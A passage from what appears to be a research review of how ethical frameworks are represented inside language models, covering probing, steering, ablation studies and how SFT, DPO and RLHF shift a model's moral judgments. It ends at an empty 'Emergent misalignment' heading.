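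The 0.04 figure is the correlation between the two directions' readings, not the cosine of the angle between them, and the design almost guarantees that it will be small. Framing and verdict are uncorrelated in the dataset, so two accurate probes must give nearly uncorrelated readings. In Qwen, the correlations Shi reports between each direction and the labels already limit the correlation between the readings to roughly −0.2 to 0.3. The result shows that a linear probe can read framing and verdict separately, but it is weaker evidence about the angle between the directions than 0.04 might suggest.

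Shi compares the verdict with a single direction that runs from rule framing to consequence framing, so the comparison doesn't measure overlap between two ethical frameworks. Shi deliberately avoids calling these framings deontology and utilitarianism, because the experiment varies how someone poses a question, not which theory the model holds.

The probe may have learned the wording more than the style of reasoning, since a simple keyword list did better than the probe on newly written questions. When Shi left one source of questions out of training and tested on it, the probe scored at least 0.90 on three sources but 0.517 on the ETHICS deontology items, where both framings open with the same words. The framing direction also didn't predict whether the model would reason from rules or consequences when the question was neutral (correlation −0.06), so a developer would learn little from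 it about which framework a model uses by default.

Shi then steered with the framing direction and measured the log odds of an "acceptable" answer over an "unacceptable" one. In Qwen, adding the vector on rule-framed questions raised the log odds by 2.0 when the correct answer was "acceptable", which multiplies the odds by about seven, and by 2.9 when it was "unacceptable". Subtracting the vector on consequence-framed questions lowered the log odds by 0.6 and 1.4, respectively. At a lower strength, the vector had about 2.3 times the effect of random vectors of the same length.

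A direction that carries almost no information about the verdict still changed it. Shi suggests that the model had learned to associate rule framing with permission. Training a model toward one framework can therefore cause spillover even when two readings are nearly independent, because later layers can turn a change in one into a change in the other.

The details of the steering are less certain. In Shi's main results, steering at layer 10 produced a rise of 2.0 on rule-framed questions with a permissive answer, but the layer-by-layer results show a fall of 1.1 for what appears to be the same intervention. Removing both directions at that layer had almost no selective effect, so the model's judgments did not depend on them alone.

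### At what depth the differences appear

Shi's framing and verdict directions were most distinct at 34% to 47% depth. Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, instead found large differences only in the final third of the layers. They gave three instruction-tuned models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, statements that people with particular personalities, politics or ethical views would or wouldn't agree with. The ethical personas were a deontologist, a utilitarian, a virtue ethicist, a cultural relativist and a moral nihilist.

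For each persona, they measured the distance between the hidden states for statements the persona would accept and those for statements it would reject. For the utilitarian persona, this shows where a model separates acceptable statements from unacceptable ones, but not where it separates utilitarians from deontologists. Distance is also a poor way to compare layers because hidden states get much longer in later layers, as Yu and colleagues point out. For the agreeableness persona in Llama-3-8B, distance grew about seventyfold, from 0.40 in an early layer to 27.6 in the last. The silhouette score, which measures how well two groups separate regardless of overall scale, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79.

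Cintas and colleagues also asked which of the 4,096 numbers in Llama's last hidden state responded unusually to each persona's statements. All five ethical personas shared 17.6% of them, compared with 9.4% for four political personas and 7.6% for five personality traits. At most 1.4% were unique to any one ethical persona. Two directions can use the same numbers and still be at right angles, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are, so this overlap doesn't establish that the ethical personas are heavily entangled. One of the five personas is moral nihilism, which denies that anything is right or wrong, so the shared numbers can hardly represent a common moral standard.

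*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* comes closest to comparing the theories themselves. In its experiments, two models reasoned about moral problems in four steps. A third model then divided 100 points for each step among five theories: Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two forms of social contract theory. A probe predicted this split from the hidden state at the end of the step. Its predictions were best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B (78% depth) and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B (21% depth).

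The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Llama had 26 layers that were almost as good as its best, and Qwen had 14. The probes failed to train properly at 23 of Qwen's late layers, so the model may encode the theories there too. The probes' error was only 17% to 22% lower than the error from predicting the usual mixture for each step.

| Study | What it measured | Where it was strongest |
|---|---|---|
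| Shi | Framing of the question, and verdict | 34–47% depth |
| Hu and colleagues | Virtue and vice for five foundations | About 53% |
| Xu and colleagues | Transfer of probes between frameworks | About 65% |
| Cintas and colleagues | Statements a persona would or wouldn't accept | Final third |
| *Moral Reasoning Trajectories* | Mixture of theories in a reasoning step | 78% in Llama, 21% in Qwen |
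| Reblitz-Richardson | Angles between six foundations | Nearly the same throughout |

These studies reached conflicting results partly because they looked for different things. The framing of Shi's questions is visible in their wording, so a model can detect it early. To tell whether a utilitarian would accept a statement, the model has to combine the statement's meaning with what it has learned about utilitarianism. The mixture of theories in a reasoning step is a property of text the model has just written, and the hidden state at the end of that text may also reflect what the model is about to write.

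Even within one model, the pattern across layers depends on the measure. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues found that posts on most foundations kept getting easier to separate from the comparison posts through the last layers. But the sparse-autoencoder features matched the foundation directions best at layer 15 of 32.

Most of the peaks in the table also show where a distinction is easiest to read, which need not be where two frameworks overlap most. Only Xu and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson measured overlap across layers. Xu and colleagues found that transfer fell after 65% depth, whereas Reblitz-Richardson's mean cosine stayed between 0.22 and 0.27 at every layer of the smaller OLMo-2. Transfer may therefore fall because of thresholds or cues specific to each dataset, while the directions stay about as close. But Reblitz-Richardson measured moral foundations in small base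 models. To settle the question for deontology and utilitarianism, researchers would have to measure both angles and transfer at every layer of one model. Xu and Sun did build directions for these two theories and found them largely interchangeable for steering.

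## Testing whether a model's judgments depend on what the frameworks share

Directions for two frameworks can lie close together in a model that uses neither of them to answer moral questions. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a case of unused moral information in *Decoded but Unused* (2026). They took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote three accounts of each: one sympathetic to the person responsible, one condemning and one abstract. They asked both the pretrained Gemma-3-4B and its instruction-tuned version, which is further trained to answer requests, whether the actions were justified.

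A probe could distinguish the sympathetic accounts from the condemning ones with 92% accuracy in the pretrained model and 97% in the tuned one, but the framing detectably affected only the tuned model's answers. In the tuned model, the sympathetic account raised the log odds of "Yes" over "No" by an average of 12.18 compared with the condemning account, which multiplies the odds by nearly 200,000. In the pretrained model, the difference was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

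Konrad and colleagues also compared the direction for framing with the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" in the model's output. The cosine similarity between the two never exceeded about 0.05 in the pretrained model, but it reached 0.31 at layer 25 of 34 in the instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning seems to have connected an existing representation to the answer.

Two interventions on the tuned model support this. In the first, the researchers replaced the last token's hidden state at layer 20 with the one from the opposite account of the same event. The model's answer moved 52% to 89% of the way to its answer for that account, depending on the direction of the swap. In the second, they took the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to this shift and replaced each head's output with its average. This cut the shift from 12.18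 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads had almost no effect.

The result for the pretrained model is harder to interpret because a pretrained model continues text and may not answer a question with a verdict. If its answers wouldn't have distinguished a rescue from a murder either, there was no judgment for the framing to affect. The comparison also includes only one pretrained model, although nine other instruction-tuned models showed the same sensitivity to framing.

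Still, probe results alone would have shown a five-point rise in accuracy after instruction tuning and missed a very large change in behaviour. Similarly, after training toward utilitarianism, a probe for deontology might work as well as before even if the model had stopped using the information the probe reads.

### Adding, removing and swapping

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found the same gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses. This gap can arise because a hidden state carries information for many purposes, and later layers respond to only some of the directions in it. If the deontology direction were at right angles to all the directions that later layers respond to, a probe could read it perfectly, but changing it would not affect the model's output.

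To find out whether a model needs a direction, researchers remove it, which they call ablation. For a direction *w* of length 1, the new hidden state is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*

which has no component left along *w*. Ablating one framework's direction also removes some of another's if the two overlap. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the deontology direction was *d* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the utilitarianism direction was *u* = (0.6, 0, 0.8). If the hidden state equals *u*, its reading on the utilitarianism direction is 1. Removing *d* leaves (0.384, −0.288, 0.8), and the reading falls to 0.87.

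*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four conditions for concluding that a model uses some information. The model must contain the information and perform worse without it. Performance must drop more than it does after removing the same amount of random information, and putting the information back should restore most of the performance.

If removing information about a concept doesn't change a model's performance, the model may still use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that another copy of the information, or another route through the network, may preserve the behaviour. Removal can also leave traces of the concept or damage other concepts.

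A weak steering effect also doesn't show that a model leaves information unused, because the model can spread the information it uses over several directions. *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier study of framing in Gemma 3 4B, added the average framing direction to the model's hidden states and recovered less than 5% of the difference in its judgments. In *Decoded but Unused*, swapping whole hidden states had a much larger effect. Removing a four-dimensional subspace at layer 25 also shrank the shift in judgments by 82%, even though the subspace excluded the "Yes"/"No" direction.

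### Moral value in judgments of grammar and price

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) used ablation to test whether one kind of value interferes with another. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very good to very bad, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of the morality and grammar of these 68 sentences were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings correlated with people's grammar ratings (0.72), but also with their moral ratings (0.45). On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop.

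The same problem appeared when the models rated economic value. The researchers added an object of known price to each action, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked the models for the object's economic value. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the morality of the action, even though morality was unrelated to the object's price. The closed models they tested and some open ones didn't show the effect on grammar, but GPT-5.4 nano's price ratings still had a correlation of 0.46 with morality.

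Cho and colleagues then built a morality direction from separate sentences about good and bad acts and intervened on it while the models gave their ratings. In Qwen2.5-7B, grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. So moral information had been distorting the model's grammar and economic ratings. Ratings of animal size and other unrelated properties did not change.

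Removing the direction once, as in ordinary ablation, did not work reliably, so Cho and colleagues subtracted it twice, which reverses a hidden state's position on it. If that direction had carried all of the moral influence, reversing it should have made sentences about bad deeds seem more grammatical, an error as large as the original one. Instead, the ratings improved, perhaps because the reversed direction cancelled out moral information elsewhere in the model. They also suggest that the model may represent morality redundantly.

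The experiment shows that overlap between two kinds of value can affect a model's output. But grammar and price are not ethical frameworks, and the interference was mostly one-way, since errors in grammar hardly affected moral ratings. Suppressing the moral direction also improved the other judgments. If two ethical frameworks interfered like this, weakening one could improve judgments under the other, and training on one might worsen judgments under the other but not vice versa.

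### Different directions with the same effect

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, the workshop study of 13 models, tested six ethical systems directly and reports that each has its own direction inside a small shared "endorsement subspace." The models' moral judgments depended on this subspace, and one system's direction could substitute for another's, although this worked better for some target systems than others.

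Two different directions can have the same effect on a model's answer. In the three-dimensional example, *d* and *u* are 69 degrees apart, but one step along either raises the first dimension, moral seriousness, by 0.6. If later layers respond only to that dimension, the two steps change the answer in the same way.

The conference's page for the study has only an abstract, which doesn't name all six models. The abstract also gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how completely one direction replaced another. Xu and Sun cite what appears to be the same work, by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, under a different title and with eleven models.

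If the finding holds, it supports the claim that moral judgments depend on something the frameworks share, though this may be approval more than moral theory. *Decoded but Unused* also suggests this, because it found that the framing direction in the tuned Gemma model was aligned with "Yes" against "No", "true" against "false" and "good" against "bad", but hardly at all with neutral pairs such as "cat" and "dog". Training that made a model more likely to approve could change its verdicts under every framework without making its account of Kant any worse. The abstract also reports that moral steering changed endorsement and the emphasis on different frameworks at similar rates, while the models continued to reason with several frameworks.

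### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun studied a model's reasons instead of its approval. They tested whether a vector built for Kantian deontology makes a model reason like a Kantian or just makes its answers more explicitly ethical. Their competing-target test compares this vector with one for act utilitarianism, because a random vector does neither and so can't distinguish the two effects.

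They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, and built the vectors from 64 moral situations. They then gave the models new situations and added each vector at layer 20, to the last token of the prompt and every token of the reply. An evaluator scored each answer for both frameworks, giving 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria and dividing the total by six.

The specificity of the Kantian vector is

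Spec(K) = *Y*<sub>K</sub>(*v*<sub>K</sub>) − *Y*<sub>K</sub>(*v*<sub>U</sub>)

where *Y*<sub>K</sub> is the Kantian score of an answer, and *v*<sub>K</sub> and *v*<sub>U</sub> are the Kantian and utilitarian vectors. Xu and Sun calculate Spec(U) the same way from the utilitarian scores and report the average of the two.

Suppose the unsteered answers score 0.50 for both frameworks. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score to 0.70 and the utilitarian score to 0.68, while the utilitarian vector raises both to 0.66. The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.20, but the utilitarian vector raises it by 0.16, so Spec(K) is only 0.70 − 0.66 = 0.04. Spec(U) is 0.66 − 0.68 = −0.02, and the average of the two is 0.01. Averaging matters because the Kantian vector is slightly stronger overall, which makes Spec(K) too high and Spec(U) too low.

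Xu and Sun decided in advance that a useful vector should have a specificity of at least 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on one criterion. They concluded that a vector fell short only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its specificity was below that threshold. The result is therefore evidence that any difference is small, whereas a nonsignificant result from an ordinary test could simply mean that the test failed to detect a difference.

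The table combines all 32 test situations, with the vectors applied at the larger of the two strengths in the main experiment. The prompting figures use the same measure, with two instructions in place of the two vectors.

| Model | Specificity of prompting | Specificity of vectors | Upper bound for vectors | Pairs of vectors giving identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
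| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

Prompting separated the frameworks almost completely, but steering with the vectors hardly did. In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer, which appealed to fairness and due process, scored 0.83 for both frameworks. Telling the model to reason as a Kantian changed the scores to 1.00 for the Kantian framework and 0.00 for the other. Steering with either vector left both scores at 0.83.

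The example also shows that the main experiment was limited because its vectors often had little effect. Even at the larger strength, they were only a sixth to a half as long as the average change that the instructions produced in the hidden state. In the first set of test situations, most of the answers that Qwen gave identically under different vectors also matched its unsteered answers, so the vectors were interchangeable there mainly because they changed so little.

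Xu and Sun therefore also tried vectors at the full length of that change and at twice that length. In Llama and Qwen, the estimates at layer 20 stayed below the margin, though several were too uncertain to rule out an effect that large. Two pairs of vectors in OLMo exceeded it, with specificities of 0.12 and 0.14. But neither pair shows control over utilitarian reasoning, since the utilitarian vector *lowered* the utilitarian score in both, and they exceeded the margin only because the Kantian vector lowered that score further.

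A second evaluator from another model family put every vector it scored on the same side of the margin. But the two evaluators' scores for Kantian reasoning correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.34). The identical answers are useful here because any consistent evaluator would score them identically.

### What the two vectors have in common

The cosines between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors were 0.85 to 0.90, which helps explain the result. For two vectors of equal length with cosine *c*, the part that separates them accounts for (1 − *c*)/2 of each vector's squared length, or 5% to 8% here. In the three-dimensional example, where the cosine was 0.36, it would be 32%.

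Xu and Sun conclude that the shared part mostly reflects being asked to apply some framework. The shared part was closer to the effect of an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework than to the effect of a non-moral paragraph of the same length as the framework definitions. Virtue ethics and two forms of social contract theory also shared it. It isn't specific to ethics, since instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective had a common component whose cosine with the ethical one was about 0.7.

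This is probably not the endorsement signal from the workshop study. Xu and Sun describe that study's directions as contrasts between frameworks, and subtracting one framework from another should cancel most of a request common to both. The two studies may have found different things that frameworks share, one tied to approving of acts and the other to following instructions. They would matter differently in fine-tuning. Training on utilitarian answers to ordinary questions, with no instruction to use a theory, might barely change the request component. If it did strengthen that component, the model might apply ethical theories more often, including ones the developer hadn't targeted.

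Xu and Sun checked that their method could detect a real difference by repeating it with optimistic and pessimistic tones. The tone vectors had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5. At twice its natural length, each vector moved answers toward its own tone, with a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28. The failure with ethical frameworks therefore doesn't mean that steering fails in general.

### Edits where the frameworks diverge

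Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, report much better control with more selective edits. Each layer of a model has attention heads followed by feed-forward units, which process the heads' output. They looked for layers where the two frameworks rely on some of the same heads but on different units. They found the heads by training probes on ETHICS, and the units by checking which had weights aligned with the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism". To push a model toward utilitarianism, they recalculated the units linked only to deontology as if the shared heads had produced no output, and left the other units alone.

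The study tested three older chat models on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The table shows the average probability of a utilitarian label when the model had to name one of the two frameworks.

| Model | No edit | Edited toward utilitarianism | Edited toward deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Llama and Yi shifted in the intended directions. Vicuna became less utilitarian whichever way the researchers pushed it, though they describe this only as a weaker response at the utilitarian end.

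A further method set the balance more finely. It extracts a utilitarian direction *u* and a deontological direction *d* at each chosen layer, then makes the smallest change to the hidden state *h* that satisfies

*k*(*d* − *u*)·*h* = log(α<sub>D</sub>/α<sub>U</sub>)

where α<sub>D</sub> and α<sub>U</sub> are the desired shares of the two frameworks and *k* is a scaling constant. When the researchers asked Llama for 70% utilitarianism, they got 72%.

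These percentages measure something different from what Xu and Sun measured. Yuan and colleagues had the answers begin with "From a" and compared the probabilities that the next word would be "utilitarian" or "deontological". They then rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1, so one framework's score can rise only if the other's falls. An edit that strengthened both kinds of reasoning, or neither, could therefore still look selective. The researchers had also chosen the units for their connection to those two words, so suppressing the units may simply make a word less likely.

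Human raters found that the rest of the answer matched the framework it named in 81% of Llama's answers and 85% of Vicuna's, so the labels were usually accurate. But once a model has written "From a utilitarian perspective", those words can act as a prompt for everything that follows. The edit might only have to change which label the model writes, and the model's ordinary ability to follow a prompt would then produce the matching reasoning.

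In response, Xu and Sun tested the direction that separates the frameworks, without the part they share. At its natural length, this direction recovered about a tenth of prompting's effect, no more than a random direction of the same length as the framework vectors. At four times that length, it recovered 19% to 43%, against at most 13% for a random direction. They also replaced the last prompt token's state at every layer with its state under a Kantian or utilitarian instruction. The model's next-word probabilities then matched those under the instruction, but the full answer recovered no more than a tenth of prompting's effect. A model can attend to the tokens of a real instruction as it writes, but changing the last token's state doesn't supply those tokens.

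This reply isn't a replication of *Where Paths Split*, because Xu and Sun used newer models and mostly edited one layer at a time, whereas Yuan and colleagues edited many. To find their directions, Xu and Sun subtracted one framework's average hidden state from the other's, while Yuan and colleagues first removed the averages and then looked for directions along which one framework's states varied much more than the other's. The most useful next step would be to score the answers from *Where Paths Split* for both frameworks, using Xu and Sun's criteria. If the utilitarian edit raised the utilitarian score and lowered the deontological one, selective edits would have done what added vectors didn't.

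### From steering to fine-tuning

None of these studies trained a model toward one ethical framework and then tested it on the others. Xu and Sun write that "Trained edits remain untested", and they suggest that trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, may separate frameworks where steering vectors can't. A steering vector makes the same change in every situation. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model, and it can teach the model to respond differently to a broken promise and a preventable death. Fine-tuning may therefore leave the shared component unchanged, or change it far more than steering did.

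The competing-target test would need little change to work on fine-tuned models. Researchers could train one copy of a model on Kantian answers and another on utilitarian answers to the same situations, then score both copies on both frameworks. If both scores rose in both copies, the training would have strengthened something the two frameworks share. If the utilitarian copy scored lower than the original model on Kantian answers, researchers could restore the original shared component and check whether the Kantian score recovered.

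## How a training update for one framework changes the others

A training step on one example also changes how the model handles other examples, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Training lowers a loss, which is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. We can see how a step on a utilitarian example changes the loss on a Kantian one by looking at a single weight matrix *W*, which turns an incoming hidden state *h* into an output *Wh*. Each example has an error signal δ, a vector giving the rate at which its loss rises as each number in *Wh* increases.

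1. For a training example *a*, the gradient of the loss with respect to *W* is the matrix δ<sub>a</sub>*h*<sub>a</sub><sup>T</sup>, which contains every number in δ<sub>a</sub> multiplied by every number in *h*<sub>a</sub>.
2. A step with learning rate η subtracts η times this gradient from *W*.
3. For another example *b*, the output of *W* therefore changes by −η(*h*<sub>a</sub>·*h*<sub>b</sub>)δ<sub>a</sub>.
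4. The dot product of that change with δ<sub>b</sub> gives the approximate change in *b*'s loss:

Δ*L*<sub>b</sub> ≈ −η (*h*<sub>a</sub>·*h*<sub>b</sub>)(δ<sub>a</sub>·δ<sub>b</sub>)

The step's effect on *b* through this matrix depends on the hidden-state product, *h*<sub>a</sub>·*h*<sub>b</sub>, and the error product, δ<sub>a</sub>·δ<sub>b</sub>. If the hidden-state product is zero, the step has no effect on *b* through this matrix. If it is positive, the step helps *b* when the error product is positive, because the same change in the output lowers both losses, and harms *b* when the error product is negative.

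For whole texts, the effect is a sum over every matrix and every pair of tokens, one from each text. This sum is the dot product of the two examples' gradients. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used this dot product to trace a model's predictions back to its training examples. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978, though the learning rate was low.

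### Agreement and conflict

Suppose *W* is the last matrix in the model and its two outputs are scores for "acceptable" and "wrong", which the model converts into probabilities. The error signal is then the model's probabilities minus the desired ones. Let the hidden-state product be 5 and the learning rate 0.1, large enough to make the effect visible.

| | Deceiving a friend | Lying to save a life |
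|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian training answer | Wrong | Acceptable |
| Its probability before the step | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| δ<sub>a</sub> | (0.4, −0.4) | (−0.6, 0.6) |
| Kantian test answer | Wrong | Wrong |
| Its probability before the step | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| δ<sub>b</sub> | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, −0.3) |
| Error product | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| Predicted change in Kantian loss | −0.12 | +0.18 |
| Actual change in Kantian loss | −0.10 | +0.22 |
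| Probability of the Kantian answer after the step | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The hidden states overlap equally in both columns, but the training step helps the Kantian answer in one and harms it in the other. Doubling the overlap would double both predicted changes, so overlap alone is no reason to expect harm. Training on everyday cases, where the theories mostly agree, should improve Kantian verdicts, while training on Transplant cases and cases of lying to save a life should make them worse.

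Training on utilitarian answers that include reasons could improve a model's Kantian verdicts but make its Kantian reasons worse, when the two frameworks agree on the verdict. After "Deceiving your friend is wrong because", a utilitarian answer and a Kantian one continue with different words, so the error product at the next token is usually negative.

### What the formula leaves out

The hidden-state product can be large even when the cosine between two probe directions is zero. For example, let *h*<sub>a</sub> = (10, 1, 0) and *h*<sub>b</sub> = (10, 0, 1), where the 10 represents everything the two prompts have in common, such as the language and the question format. The directions that mark the two frameworks, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are at right angles, but the hidden-state product is 100. Training on one framework could then change the other a great deal, so a low cosine between their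 directions is poor reassurance for a developer.

The formula also describes a single small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. Garima and colleagues note that the formula needs changing for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient and are standard for language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of needless refusals, uses a related equation but applies it only to the first token of an answer, because whole answers are harder to analyse.

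*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that error signals change more during training than the similarities between examples do. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) shows that the gradient product of two examples with different labels shrinks toward zero as a classifier becomes confident about both. This suggests that in the case of the life-saving lie, the interference would fade if the model can tell a request for Kantian analysis from an ordinary question, because it could then learn to answer both correctly. If it can't, each training step toward "acceptable" would make the Kantian answer less likely, and the damage would accumulate.

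### The three objectives

SFT, DPO and RLHF all change weights by gradient steps, so the formula applies to each of them, but they choose and weight their training answers differently. In the formulas below, *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, π(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model gives the answer, and π<sub>0</sub> the model before training. Each method minimises its own loss:

SFT: −E[log π(*y*|*x*)]

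DPO: −E[log σ(*m*)], where *m* = β log(π(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*)) − β log(π(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*)/π<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*))

RLHF: −E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] + β KL(π‖π<sub>0</sub>)

E is an average over the training data, *y*<sub>w</sub> and *y*<sub>l</sub> are the preferred and rejected answers, and *r* is the reward model's score. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one, and is zero if the distribution hasn't changed.

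| | SFT | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | People or another model | Usually a fixed set of pairs | The model in training |
| Weight on each answer | Equal | Positive if preferred, negative if rejected | Higher for better-scoring answers, often negative for poor ones |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | None | Built into *m* | A separate KL term |

In DPO, the size of the weight is βσ(−*m*), which falls from 0.5β at the start, when *m* is 0, to about 0.05β when *m* reaches 3. The model therefore learns most from pairs it doesn't yet separate.

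A negative weight reverses an answer's effect on everything similar to it. Rejecting a good Kantian answer therefore probably makes other Kantian answers less likely too, whereas rejecting a badly argued utilitarian one does not directly discourage Kantian reasoning. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how DPO's push against rejected answers can also lower the probability of preferred ones.

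### Which method disturbs other behaviour least

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct dozens of times with different settings and tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods scored similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier ability. The reward depended only on whether an answer succeeded, and they used no KL penalty.

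Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. A curve based on KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. In the classifier, changes in hidden states accounted for only 52% to 55%, and changes in weights for 34% to 58%.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether the benefit came from penalising wrong answers or from training on the model's own answers (on-policy training). A version that rewarded correct answers without penalising wrong ones did about as well as the full method. SimPO, a method related to DPO that penalises wrong answers from a fixed set, did about as badly as SFT. This suggests that DPO on fixed pairs would disturb a model more than RLHF does.

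Their explanation is that many different answers can succeed. A model trained on its own successful answers changes only as much as it needs to, whereas SFT pulls it toward whatever answers the developer supplied. SFT can also do well if those answers are close to the model's own. In the image classifier, SFT on the correct labels nearest to the original predictions preserved more than reinforcement learning did.

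*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning across several models and tasks. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning barely reduced the ability of a family of reasoning models to follow instructions. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), a theoretical study of a very simple classifier, suggests one reason for SFT's greater forgetting. Even correct examples have a style, and learning that style can change judgments the model already made correctly. If a developer has another model write the utilitarian answers, SFT will teach that model's style along with the utilitarianism.

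Later work has weakened the case for reinforcement learning. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained small models to match a larger model's next-word probabilities, so they could vary whether the small model or the large one wrote the training text while keeping everything else fixed. Average scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. Which model wrote the text made much less difference. With one of the two loss functions, the lower rate also scored almost as well as the higher one on the new task.

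This doesn't refute *RL's Razor*, because matching a teacher's full probabilities gives much richer feedback than copying its text, and Piskorz and colleagues didn't compare SFT with reinforcement learning directly. But it means a developer who sees damage after SFT should try a lower learning rate before paying for RLHF.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenged the claim more directly in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained image-and-text models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. They argue that earlier tests used old or narrow datasets, which the models may already have been exposed to and could retain more easily.

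The size of the change also doesn't fully predict the damage. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), SFT and a form of on-policy training moved a model's outputs by almost the same distance, but the SFT model retained 83% of its earlier performance while the on-policy model retained 95%. The experiment measured distance differently from *RL's Razor*, which used KL divergence.

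None of these experiments trained a model on one ethical framework and tested it on another. They mostly measured skills unrelated to the new task, and a model can learn chemistry without losing what it knows about tool use. A utilitarian reward on the life-saving lie, however, directly reinforces abandoning the Kantian verdict. On-policy training finds a way to earn the reward that stays close to the original model, but when the reward conflicts with Kantian verdicts, even the closest solution changes them. On-policy training should have a greater advantage in preserving the model's ability to give a Kantian analysis on request, because earning the utilitarian reward doesn't require changing that analysis.

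### Whether SFT or preference training sets a model's values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on contested questions during training. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on one of two general SFT datasets. At intervals, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was for, against or neutral on the topic.

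Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions quickly. On immigration, training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on the synthetic Alpaca dataset instead raised the average probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, but 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, which matches the direction of each shift.

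Bhatia and colleagues then applied DPO, SimPO and PPO (the classic RLHF algorithm), using two standard preference datasets. They conclude that these methods change values little or not at all, which is too strong for some of their own results. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, which is more than Alpaca had changed Llama's support on immigration.

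Preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style, so they give a model little signal to change its values. To test this explanation, the researchers generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training with DPO to favour the supportive answers on immigration raised Llama's support by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO did not raise it at all. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more change. They also report that a smaller β kept the DPO-trained model closer to its starting point, which is the reverse of β's usual effect, so developers should test this setting.

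This may explain why later preference learning left the endorsement subspace unchanged in *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, since ordinary preference data may contain too little moral disagreement to reshape it. Pairing utilitarian answers with Kantian ones adds that disagreement, so DPO on such pairs may change the subspace. However, *Value Drifts* measured political positions, and a model's position on immigration can change without a change in how it reasons about right and wrong.

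### Emergent misalignment

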